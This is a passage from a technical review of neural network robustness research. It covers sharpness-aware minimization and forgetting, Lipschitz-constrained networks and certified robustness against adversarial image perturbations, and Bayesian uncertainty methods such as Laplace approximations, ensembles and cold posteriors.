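Watts and colleagues trained models with 20 to 150 million weights and fine-tuned them on five datasets. In their main setting, with 60 million weights, fine-tuning on computer code raised the original loss by about 0.5 for models trained with AdamW and by 0.1 for those trained with SAM, at equal performance on the new task. SAM's advantage persisted when they compared models with equal loss before fine-tuning, so it wasn't just due to slower learning. Using higher learning rates, or lowering the rate over a shorter period at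 the end of training, also reduced forgetting. They measured lower curvature in the direction of fine-tuning for SAM, as their explanation requires. Their approximation usually overestimated the damage, especially after long training, so it is more useful as a rough upper limit than as a prediction.

They also tried SAM late in the training of OLMo-2-1B, an openly released model with about a billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version's average benchmark score was 42.9, against 43.2 with the standard recipe. Fine-tuning then lowered its score by less than the standard version's: 31% less with one mathematics dataset, 22% less with another and 35% less with a set of general instructions. Quantizing to 4 bits lowered it by 40% less. The paper's conclusion reports no improvement with a collection of texts about music, although an earlier passage counts that dataset among the successes.

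This version of the claim has held in tests so far, on models with up to a billion weights, and it is much more modest than Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's claim about flatness. Low sharpness means that the loss rises slowly when the weights change, and in this setting they do change. Watts and colleagues leave open whether the benefit extends to reinforcement learning and to training on human preferences, two common later stages of language model training.

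## Lipschitz bounds, from 2013 to 2026

A small Lipschitz constant limits how much a change to a network's input can affect its output. This makes it a more natural remedy for adversarial examples than flatness, which limits the effect of small changes to the weights. Researchers proposed it almost as soon as they noticed adversarial examples in deep networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that changes too small to see could make accurate image classifiers err. As a partial explanation, they bounded how much each layer could magnify a change in its input, and found that the bounds were large. They noted that small bounds would rule out adversarial examples close to an input, but that large bounds don't prove that any exist. They already hoped for a wider benefit, suggesting that penalizing the bounds during training might also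 help generalization.

One clear advantage of the Lipschitz constant over sharpness is that it depends only on the function a network computes, so reparametrization can't change it. The usual estimate of the constant does depend on the weights, though, and much of the research since 2013 has tried to get around that.

### From a constant to a certificate

Suppose a classifier gives each class a score and has Lipschitz constant L, with all distances Euclidean. If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, the list of scores moves by at most L × r. To change the answer, the attacker has to close the margin m between the top two scores. The smallest change that does this lowers the top score by m/2 and raises the other by m/2, which moves the list of scores by √((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2. L × r must therefore be at least m/√2, so no perturbation shorter than m/(√2 · L) can change the answer.

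That distance is the certificate. If the scores are 2.0, 1.2 and 0.1 and L is 1, the margin is 0.8 and the certified radius is about 0.57. The radius for the linear classifier with weights (3, 4) was 7/5, with no √2 in the formula, because that classifier had a single score and a threshold at zero. Once L is known, computing the certificate takes one ordinary run of the network. Adversarial training provides no such guarantee, although Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proved that one form of it is equivalent to penalizing how much the network magnifies changes around its training data.

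A large margin guarantees little robustness if the constant is large. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary 56-layer network classified it with a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The formula implies that this network's constant is at least 100. A network with a constant of at most 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same photograph.

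Pixel values in these experiments run from 0 to 1. The two most common radii for ImageNet are 36/255, or about 0.14, and 1. A perturbation of length 1 can take one colour value in one pixel from its minimum to its maximum. If it is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image, it changes each value by about 0.0026, less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Blurring an image or pasting a sticker onto it usually changes it far more.

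### Why the usual bound is loose

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for the general case. The usual substitute is an upper bound, found by multiplying the constants of the layers. If the first layer can at most double a change and the second can at most triple it, together they magnify it at most sixfold. The constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can lengthen a vector, and the constant of a ReLU is 1.

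The product is exact only if the direction that each layer stretches most feeds into the direction that the next layer stretches most. Ordinary training doesn't align these directions, and the errors compound with depth. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which the product exceeded better estimates by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰. Its simplest example has two ReLU units in a row, with weights 1,000 and −1,000. The first unit never outputs a negative number, so the second always outputs zero and the true constant is 0, although the product is a million.

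Reparametrization can inflate the product too. The function relu(x₁) + relu(x₂) has a first layer of norm 1 and a second of norm √2, and their product, √2, is the true Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 raises the product to 10.05. Kuang and colleagues prove that such rescaling can make the bound of any ReLU network arbitrarily large. Rescaling can also lower the bound. For a small three-layer network trained on handwritten digits, searching for the best rescaling lowered the product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. A method based on convex optimization found a tighter bound of 17.88 but took almost five minutes.

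Published constants for single components have also been too high. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, has a constant of 1/2, where earlier work had used 1.

### Orthogonal layers

Most researchers now build networks whose Lipschitz constant is known in advance, because a better estimate doesn't make a sensitive network robust. They usually use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. A stack of orthogonal layers has a product bound of 1, and this bound is much closer to the true constant than in an ordinary network because no linear layer shrinks a difference that an earlier one has passed on.

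It is hard to keep the matrices orthogonal while training changes them. Parseval networks, which Moustapha Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty that grows as a matrix departs from orthogonality. Training must also reduce the ordinary loss, so the matrices end up only nearly orthogonal and the Lipschitz constant isn't strictly guaranteed.

Later designs ensure that the matrix is always orthogonal by training other parameters and computing the matrix from them. In two dimensions, for example, one can train an angle and build the rotation matrix from it, which is orthogonal for every angle. In larger layers, this conversion takes a lot of computation, and training has to repeat it at every step. A third approach starts with an orthogonal matrix and changes the training algorithm so that the matrix stays orthogonal after each step.

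Knowing the Lipschitz constant isn't enough, because ordinary training under this constraint can produce a network with margins close to zero. Researchers therefore train for large margins, often by subtracting a fixed offset from the correct class's score before computing the loss, so that the loss is low only when the correct class outscores the others by more than the offset.

Methods other than orthogonality may also make the product bound useful. Kuang and colleagues replaced the ReLU with pairs of cosines and sines, which preserve the length of small changes, and trained directly against the bound. For classification, this gave a lower loss than four more elaborate constructions under most of the limits they tested.

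### Can such networks represent enough?

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, accepted that a small Lipschitz constant could make a network robust, but argued that the methods for computing it had theoretical and practical limits. For example, the absolute value function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it as relu(x) + relu(−x), but the incoming weights (1, −1) and the outgoing weights (1, 1) each have norm √2, so multiplying the norms gives a bound of 2.

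No stack of plain ReLU layers can reach 1. With a product bound of 1, the output can change as fast as the input only if no layer shrinks the change, but a ReLU sets negative inputs to zero. The units carrying the signal would have to stay active for both positive and negative x, which would make the network linear. A ReLU network held to a product bound of 1 is therefore flatter than a Lipschitz constant of 1 requires, which reduces its margin.

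Cem Anil and colleagues answered in 2018 with a different activation, GroupSort, which sorts small groups of values instead of setting negative ones to zero. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it doesn't shrink the vector. To compute |x|, the first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2, sorting puts the larger one first, and the last layer divides their difference by √2. Both weight vectors have norm 1, so the product of the norms is exactly 1. Anil's group proved that GroupSort networks can approximate every function with a bounded Lipschitz constant. As Brau and colleagues point out, the proof defines distance as the largest change in any one input value, and it doesn't transfer directly to the Euclidean distance used in the certificate.

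ReLUs also work with a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. The function x + 2·relu(−x) equals |x|, and one published type of layer has this form, with a constant of 1. In 2025 Davide Murari and colleagues proved that residual ReLU networks with a constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with the same constant. Whether this holds for several outputs, which most classifiers need, remains open. These theorems remove the objection in principle, but they set no limit on the size of the network.

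### How large a smooth network must be

In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a lower bound on model size, which they called a universal law of robustness. A model with about n parameters can be enough to fit n training examples that have d input values each and some noise in the labels. But to fit them and also keep its Lipschitz constant small as the problem grows, the model needs about n × d parameters. With p parameters, the constant is at least of the order of √(nd/p), so a model with a hundredth of the required size has a constant of at least about 10.

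CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, and multiplying the two gives a requirement of about 150 million parameters. ImageNet has about 1.28 million images of 150,528 values each, which gives about 190 billion. The real requirement may be much lower, because photographs vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels allows.

The theorem gives a size that a network must reach to be smooth, but training may not find a smooth network even at that size. It also applies only to models that fit some of the noise in their training data. Bubeck and Sellke had to assume that the data are spread out in a particular way. A later extension by Wu and colleagues covers any bounded data, but its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grows only as n to the power 1/d, where n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 that is 1.004, so the extension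 places almost no constraint on image models.

### LipNeXt

For years, networks with guaranteed Lipschitz constants were far smaller than the law would suggest. Most had no more than 32 million weights, and making them larger soon stopped helping. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) attributed much of this to the computation needed to keep matrices orthogonal. They used the third approach, moving along the set of orthogonal matrices, and noticed that large networks need such small steps that a few terms of a series approximate each move well. To keep errors from accumulating, they reset each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

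LipNeXt also dropped convolutions. The paper proved that a convolution on a single channel can preserve all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly changing its sign. The model therefore shifts some of its features by one position in each of four directions, and otherwise uses orthogonal matrices and an activation that takes the absolute value of some features. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

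The table shows ImageNet results, with ordinary accuracy followed by certified robust accuracy in each cell. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius.

| Model | Weights | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% / 37.6% | not given |
| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | not given |
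| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At radius 1, the largest model classifies 41% of images correctly, and just over half of those answers are guaranteed to be stable. At the smaller radius, it classifies 57% correctly, compared with about 78% for the best of the 56 ordinary vision transformers in the sharpness study by Andriushchenko and colleagues. Certified robust accuracy is a lower bound, so some of the answers without a guarantee may also be stable.

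The gain at radius 1 is large, but the comparison is with a model about 40 times smaller. BRONet has less than a twentieth of LipNeXt's weights, yet when trained with extra generated images it comes within half a point of LipNeXt at radius 36/255. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion weights added only about one point at either radius. In a smaller experiment with 400 ImageNet classes, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose steadily from 22.9% to 30.0% as Hu and colleagues widened the layers fourfold, but extra depth stopped helping after 64 layers.

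The amount of training data also limits certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million weights raised ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. A version with 512 million weights, trained with millions of additional images from a generative model, reached 92.7% ordinary accuracy and 55.8% certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite a finding by Prach and Lampert that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training data adds about five points of certified accuracy. This is useful, but the amount of data needed for further gains grows quickly.

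The original claim that controlling the Lipschitz constant protects against adversarial examples has held, but only for small Euclidean perturbations, mostly of images, and with a substantial loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Limits of the certificates

A certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, whether or not it is right. If a network confidently mistakes a wolf for a dog, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every nearby image. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, which counts a certified answer only if it is correct.

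Standard attention, the mechanism at the centre of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant when inputs can be arbitrarily large. Attention replaces each item in a sequence with a weighted average of all the items, and the weights depend on products of the items. For a sequence of two numbers, a and b, with every learned parameter equal to 1, the output for the first item is the average of a and b with weights proportional to exp(a·a) and exp(a·b). At a = 0, this output changes with a at a rate of 1/2 + b²/4, which is 25.5 when b is 10 and about 2,500 when b is 100. Researchers have built attention-like layers that do have a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

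Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by adding random noise to many copies of an input, running any classifier on them, and taking a vote. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ makes the vote a smooth function of the input, however erratic the classifier is. If p is the probability that a noisy copy is assigned to a given class, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, then Φ⁻¹(p) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ, so smoothing is another way of imposing a Lipschitz bound. The certified radius is (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two leading classes. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is about 0.64.

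Estimating the vote takes thousands or tens of thousands of runs per image, and the guarantee can fail with a small probability, usually below 0.1% according to Hu and colleagues. The difference in computing time is greatest for tasks with large outputs. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), Massena, Friedrich and colleagues built networks with a known Lipschitz constant that label every pixel of a street scene. They computed certificates for 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images in less than 0.1 seconds, about 600 times faster than with smoothing. Their method assumes that the attacker flips the least secure pixels first. If every pixel has a certified radius of 0.1, a perturbation of length 1 can flip at most 100 of them, because the squares of the flipped pixels' radii cannot add up to more than the square of the perturbation's length.

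A guarantee proved for real numbers can also fail in software. While writing a formally verified certifier, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the published code of GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the faulty code certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, but attacks within that distance succeeded more often than would be possible if the certificates were correct.

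One source of such errors is the power method, a common way to estimate a spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. Its estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small a constant and too large a radius. An underestimate of 1.7% in each of 30 layers would inflate the radius by about 65%. Other methods approach the true value from above, so stopping early doesn't inflate the radius. Low-precision arithmetic, which LipNeXt uses in training, can also make the computed constant differ from the one in the proof.

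### Calibration

The wider claim is still made. Luo and colleagues write that Lipschitz continuity governs robustness, generalization and training dynamics, and call it "a fundamental principle for building and analyzing trustworthy neural networks". Calibration has had one of the most direct tests of these wider promises. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with the Lipschitz constant held at different values. The table also includes ordinary training, adversarial training and two versions of their own method. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, at radius 0.5.

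| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Certified at 36/255 | Under attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 4.7%, overconfident | none | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.0% | 7.7%, overconfident | none | 61.9% |
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 23.0%, underconfident | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 13.5%, underconfident | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 1.6% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 5.5%, overconfident | 0.8% | 32.8% |
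| LiST | 86.6% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 43.3% |
| LiST with an offset of 3 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 63.1% | 53.0% |

The smallest Lipschitz constant gave the worst calibration because limiting the constant also limits the gaps between scores, which determine confidence. With ten classes, a network whose top score beats each of the other nine by 1 is only 23% confident, even if it is nearly always right. Raising the constant removes this underconfidence and eventually produces the familiar overconfidence.

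LiST searches for the constant in between. After each pass through the training data, it finds the temperature that would best calibrate the network on held-out images, then divides the permitted constant by it. This halves the constant if the temperature is 2, which means the network is overconfident, and doubles it if the temperature is 0.5, which means the network is underconfident. On CIFAR-10, the constant settled near 35 from starting values between 0.01 and 10. It settled near 25 on CIFAR-100 and near 15 on Tiny-ImageNet, so LiST has to find the right value again for each task.

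Changing the Lipschitz constant L during training also changes what the network learns, which temperature scaling does not do. Chiron and colleagues found that a network trained with L = 1 needed its scores multiplied by only 1.85 to be calibrated, but that L had to be about 32 for networks to be calibrated without rescaling.

LiST produces networks that have both good calibration and a certificate, but the calibration does not come from a small Lipschitz constant. Its first version certifies far fewer images than the network with L = 4. The version with an offset certifies slightly more images than that network and is much better calibrated, but it is slightly less accurate. Temperature scaling would probably have removed much of the competing methods' calibration error with almost no extra computation, but Chiron and colleagues did not apply it to any of them. The first version's results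 also vary considerably, since a second experiment in the paper with the same CIFAR-10 setting gives a calibration error of 1.27% and a certified accuracy of 25.8%.

Two more results in the table cast doubt on the original claim. The network with L = 1 certified fewer images than the one with L = 4, because the tighter limit reduced its accuracy and margins too much. The network with L = 128 kept 32.8% accuracy under attack at radius 0.5 but certified only 0.8% of images at a much smaller radius. AutoAttack may have missed some adversarial examples, but a difference this large suggests that the certificate greatly understates the network's robustness.

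### Generalization

Theorems from 2017 and 2018 support the idea that controlling a network's Lipschitz constant helps generalization. For some families of networks, they bound the generalization gap by a quantity proportional to L/√n, where L is the Lipschitz constant and n is the number of training examples. In theory, halving L would tighten the bound as much as collecting four times as much data.

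Measured results offer little support for using this as a recipe. In Chiron and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on test images rose from 63.1% to 88.6% as the constant rose from 1 to 128, and the unconstrained network did better still. The theorems concern only the gap, so this doesn't contradict them. LipNeXt's results on CIFAR-10 show that a fixed constant doesn't prevent overfitting. Both the smaller and the larger model had a constant of at most 1, but the larger one had lower certified accuracy on new images until Hu and colleagues added generated data. Products of spectral norms were also among the 24 measures that failed Dziugaite and colleagues' worst-case test.

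*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves an inequality that shows why a small Lipschitz constant L doesn't guarantee low error on new data. Suppose the labels contain noise with variance σ², the squared error on the training data is R, and an attacker can move each input by at most ρ. Then the error under attack on the training data is at most (√R + Lρ)², while the error on new data is at least σ² with or without an attack. With σ² = 0.25, R = 0.04 and Lρ = 0.1, the training error under attack is at most 0.09, so the gap is at least 0.16. Reducing L lowers the bound on the training error, but a smooth function that has memorized noise still has an error of at least 0.25 on new data.

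### Readable gradients

The Lipschitz constant limits the length of the input gradient, but a picture of the gradient is useful mainly for its direction. Doubling the linear classifier's weights doubled its Lipschitz constant without changing the picture, so a small constant alone can't make gradients readable.

A stronger condition gives the gradient a clear meaning. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, whose score equals the distance from the input to the decision boundary. Near the boundary, their gradient has length exactly 1 and points along the shortest path across it. The certificate therefore equals the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation, though a person may not recognize anything in that perturbation.

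Some evidence from photographs suggests that Lipschitz control makes gradients more readable. Mathieu Serrurier and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 gave less noisy gradient pictures than ordinary networks, and that on ImageNet these pictures agreed better with the regions that people consider important. But they also trained these networks with a loss from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. It is still open whether Lipschitz control alone has this effect.

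### Stable training

The claim that Lipschitz bounds make training stable is best supported in generative adversarial networks (GANs), where one network produces images and a second, the critic, learns to tell them from real ones. In the Wasserstein GAN, the critic estimates a distance between the two sets of images. The definition of that distance allows only functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the constraint is part of the task. Spectral normalization, which Takeru Miyato and colleagues introduced for GANs in 2018, enforces the constraint by dividing each weight matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm. Some circuit simulations need a limit for a similar reason: they repeat a calculation until it settles, which is guaranteed if each repetition shrinks differences.

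Ordinary classifiers don't depend on such a constraint, and the evidence for them is mixed. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues could train LipNeXt in 16-bit arithmetic, but LiResNet sometimes produced numbers too large for that format, so they had to train it at higher precision. Both designs control the Lipschitz constant, but LiResNet does so by estimating each block's constant and penalizing the product, which was a likely source of the overflow. For transformers, Brau and colleagues consider Lipschitz layers better suited to stabilizing training than to certification, but they leave open whether successful training needs the property.

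## Bayesian uncertainty, from 2015 to 2026

The Bayesian proposal is to average the predictions of many networks, whereas flatness and the Lipschitz constant are properties of a single trained network. Many settings of the weights fit the same training data, but they tend to disagree about inputs unlike that data, so averaging their predictions should lower confidence on such inputs. The proposal was first meant to fix overconfidence. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) also lists better predictions among the promised benefits, and other researchers came to expect protection against distribution shift and adversarial examples.

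### Averaging over many networks

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a setting of the weights is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the training labels. To classify a new input, Bayesian inference averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by their posterior probabilities. If three equally probable settings give "cat" a probability of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.10, the average is 0.68. Ordinary training would keep only one of the three, quite possibly one that gives "cat" 0.95 or more.

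A network with millions of weights has far too many settings for an exact average. Three approximations made the idea practical.

Charles Blundell and colleagues published Bayes by Backprop in 2015. It gives each weight a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single value. Each training step draws random weights from these distributions, measures the loss and adjusts the means and standard deviations, with a penalty for moving away from the prior. The method treats the weights as independent, which is known as the mean-field assumption. It stores roughly twice as many values.

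Monte Carlo dropout, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016, needs even less change. It continues to switch off random parts of the network after training, runs each input through the network many times and averages the answers. Gal and Ghahramani justified this as approximate Bayesian inference.

David MacKay applied the Laplace approximation to neural networks in 1992, and Hippolyt Ritter and colleagues adapted it to larger ones in 2018. The method places a Gaussian distribution centered on the weights of a trained network. The Gaussian's covariance is the inverse of the curvature of the loss, including the prior's contribution, so a flat minimum gives a wide posterior.

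The main competing method is the deep ensemble, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2017. It averages the predictions of several ordinary networks trained from different random starting points. With five networks, for example, training and prediction each take five times the computation of a single network.

### Confidence far from the data

The clearest theoretical case for the Bayesian approach concerns inputs very far from the training data. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that an ordinary ReLU classifier becomes arbitrarily confident there. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is linear within each. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the score changes linearly with the multiplier, and for almost every input the confidence tends to 1. Temperature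 scaling can't prevent this, because dividing an unbounded score by a fixed number leaves it unbounded.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to stop the overconfidence. If the last layer has inputs φ and its weights have mean μ and covariance Σ, the score has mean m = μ·φ and variance v = φᵀΣφ. The average of the logistic function σ over the score's distribution has no exact formula, but a standard approximation gives a confidence of σ(|m|/√(1 + πv/8)).

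Far from the data, φ grows in proportion to δ. Doubling φ doubles the mean of the score and quadruples its variance, so the square root in the denominator grows as fast as the numerator and their ratio approaches a constant. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the confidence in this limit is at most σ(‖μ‖/√(πλ/8)), where ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean weight vector and λ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction.

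The linear classifier with weights (3, 4) shows both the benefit and the drawback of Bayesian uncertainty. Suppose the training data lay mostly along the direction (1, 1), leaving the weights with a variance of 0.1 in that direction and 25 along (1, −1), where there was almost no data.

| Input | Confidence with fixed weights | Confidence with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.73 | 0.55 |
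| (10, −10) | 0.99995 | 0.56 |
| (1, 1) | 0.9991 | 0.9988 |
| (10, 10) | above 0.9999999999 | above 0.9999999999 |

Along the unexplored direction, averaging keeps the confidence close to one half at any distance. Along the explored direction, the confidence still has a limit, but it is only about one part in a hundred billion below 1. The general bound has to hold in every direction, so it depends on the smallest variance, and training data reduce variance. A wider prior helps only up to a point, because the posterior stays narrow under any prior where the data have fixed the weights. A wider prior also lowers the confidence on familiar inputs, where the original confidence may have been right.

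Kristiadi and colleagues tested the method on pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart, using random noise multiplied by 100 as the distant input. Ordinary networks classified the noise with an average confidence between 98.8% and 100%. With a Laplace approximation on the last layer, the averages were between 50.6% and 67.5%, close to the ideal of 50%. For two classes, the approximation divides the score by a positive number, which can't change any answer and so doesn't affect accuracy. But confidence on ordinary test images also fell, from 99.9% to 79.4% for one pair of handwritten digits, which makes the network underconfident if it classifies nearly all of those digits correctly.

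The theorem covers only two classes, and results with more classes varied. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method lowered average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for a ten-class CIFAR-10 network, but only from 100% to 99.9% for a network trained on all ten digits. A Laplace approximation over every layer lowered the digit network's confidence to 55.6%, but took over 20 times as long to make predictions. Kristiadi and colleagues had chosen the prior's variance partly to give low confidence on random noise, which makes the scaled-noise test easier. The gains were smaller on photographs from other datasets. The chance that a CIFAR-10 network was less confident about a photographed house number than about a CIFAR-10 test image rose from 95.8% to 96.4%.

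The paper calls being "a bit Bayesian" a sufficient condition for calibrated uncertainty in ReLU networks. Its theorem shows only that averaging prevents confidence from rising all the way to 1 at extreme distances from the training data. It doesn't establish that a network is calibrated on the inputs it is likely to receive.

### Calibration under distribution shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) had already compared many of these methods on more ordinary kinds of shift. They corrupted test photographs with 16 effects, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. The table gives the calibration error over these 80 corrupted test sets. The upper quartile is the level that a quarter of the sets exceeded.

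| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | not given |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 |
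| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 |

Ovadia and colleagues could not get variational inference, the family of methods that includes Bayes by Backprop, to work well on ImageNet.

Averaging helped, and the ensemble performed best under the harsher corruptions. Its advantage did not come from having more weights, since doubling the filters in an ordinary network did not improve calibration under medium or strong shift. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar images and under mild shift but did worse as the shift grew, because the temperature that suits clean images is wrong for badly corrupted ones.

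On CIFAR-10, the last-layer methods were no better calibrated than the ordinary network, which counts against the idea that a little Bayesian inference is enough. Ovadia and colleagues did not test the last-layer Laplace approximation, so their result doesn't contradict Kristiadi's, but it shows that a distribution over the last layer's weights isn't sufficient for calibration under dataset shift.

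The ranking also depended on the task. Variational inference did best on shifted handwritten digits. When Ovadia and colleagues tested the prediction of ad clicks with some categories replaced by random ones, the ensemble's median calibration error was 0.100, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 0.097. Dropout did better, at 0.085, and temperature scaling did worse, at 0.113. In another test, networks trained to recognize ten kinds of bacteria from DNA also received sequences from 60 unfamiliar kinds. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right.

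### Cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled weights from the posterior by adding carefully controlled noise to training. The average over these samples predicted worse than a single ordinary network. This cast doubt on what the success of ensembles might suggest, that Bayesian methods would do even better if they approximated the posterior more accurately.

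Cooling the posterior improved predictions. Cooling raises the posterior to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales it to sum to 1. At T = 1, nothing changes. A lower T concentrates probability on the best-fitting settings, and at T = 0 only the most probable setting remains. For a Gaussian posterior, cooling multiplies the variance by T. Cooling is equivalent to counting every training example 1/T times and sharpening the prior to match, so at T = 1/100 each image counts as a hundred independent images.

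Wenzel and colleagues found a large improvement at temperatures below 1/10 for a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, and the cooled average at 1/10,000 still beat the ordinary network. For a network that judged whether film reviews were favourable, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. They called this improvement at low temperatures the cold posterior effect. Under Bayesian theory, a temperature of 1 should be best if the prior and the assumptions about the data are right, so the effect implies a fault in one of these or in the sampling.

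Cooling the posterior was also common in earlier work. Wenzel and colleagues listed eight papers that had done it, one of them by accident because of an implementation mistake. They knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at T = 1, the setting that follows Bayes' rule. Some of the evidence that Bayesian methods work therefore came from methods that depart from Bayes' rule.

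They checked the likely causes in turn. Their sampler agreed closely with a more exact one on small artificial problems, where T = 1 was best, as expected. Changing the batch size made little difference. The prior seemed a more likely cause. It was a standard Gaussian on every weight, and a network drawn at random from it assigned nearly all CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes, which is implausible for photographs. But changing the variance of the Gaussian did not remove the effect, and larger networks showed it more strongly.

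### Near-exact sampling

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tried to remove as much of the approximation as possible. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over the loss surface. The particle gets a random push, the program follows its path in tiny steps, and a check accepts or rejects its final position. Given enough time, the accepted positions follow the posterior exactly. For CIFAR-10, each sample took about 70,000 steps, and each step needed a gradient over the whole training set. The full run of 720 samples took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data, spread over 512 specialized processors. This is impractical for ordinary use, but it gives a standard for judging methods that need less computation.

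The table shows accuracy on ordinary and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The last column gives the share of ordinary test images on which each method predicted the same class as the near-exact average.

| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-exact sampling | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
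| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Simple noisy-gradient sampling | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |
| Cyclical noisy-gradient sampling | 89.6% | 76.4% | 92.7% |

(For near-exact sampling, agreement compares one run of the sampler with the other two.)

The Bayesian average did very well at T = 1 on both ordinary images and the film reviews. Izmailov and colleagues blamed the cold posterior effect mostly on data augmentation. Randomly shifted and flipped copies of an image add information that the usual Bayesian formula leaves out, and cooling makes up for this by giving the data more weight. When they reran Wenzel's code without augmentation, the effect disappeared. Wenzel's group had tried something similar and tentatively concluded that the effect remained.

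The accuracy lost by giving up augmentation is easy to miss. Near-exact sampling without augmentation reached 89.6% on CIFAR-10, up from a baseline of 83.4%, but an ordinary 20-layer network trained with augmentation in Wenzel's experiments reached 92.2%. The comparison is only rough, because the networks differed slightly and the sampler used only about four fifths of the training images.

Bayesian averaging also helped detect inputs unlike the training data. The probability that the averaged model was less confident about a house number than about a familiar image was 0.88, compared with 0.85 for an ensemble. A detector designed for this task, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes, did much better, scoring 0.99.

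Surprisingly, better approximations to the posterior were less accurate on corrupted images. The near-exact average was six points less accurate than an ensemble and no better than one ordinary network. Cyclical sampling, which approximates the posterior more closely than the simpler sampler, was also less accurate than that sampler.

### Weights that the data never tested

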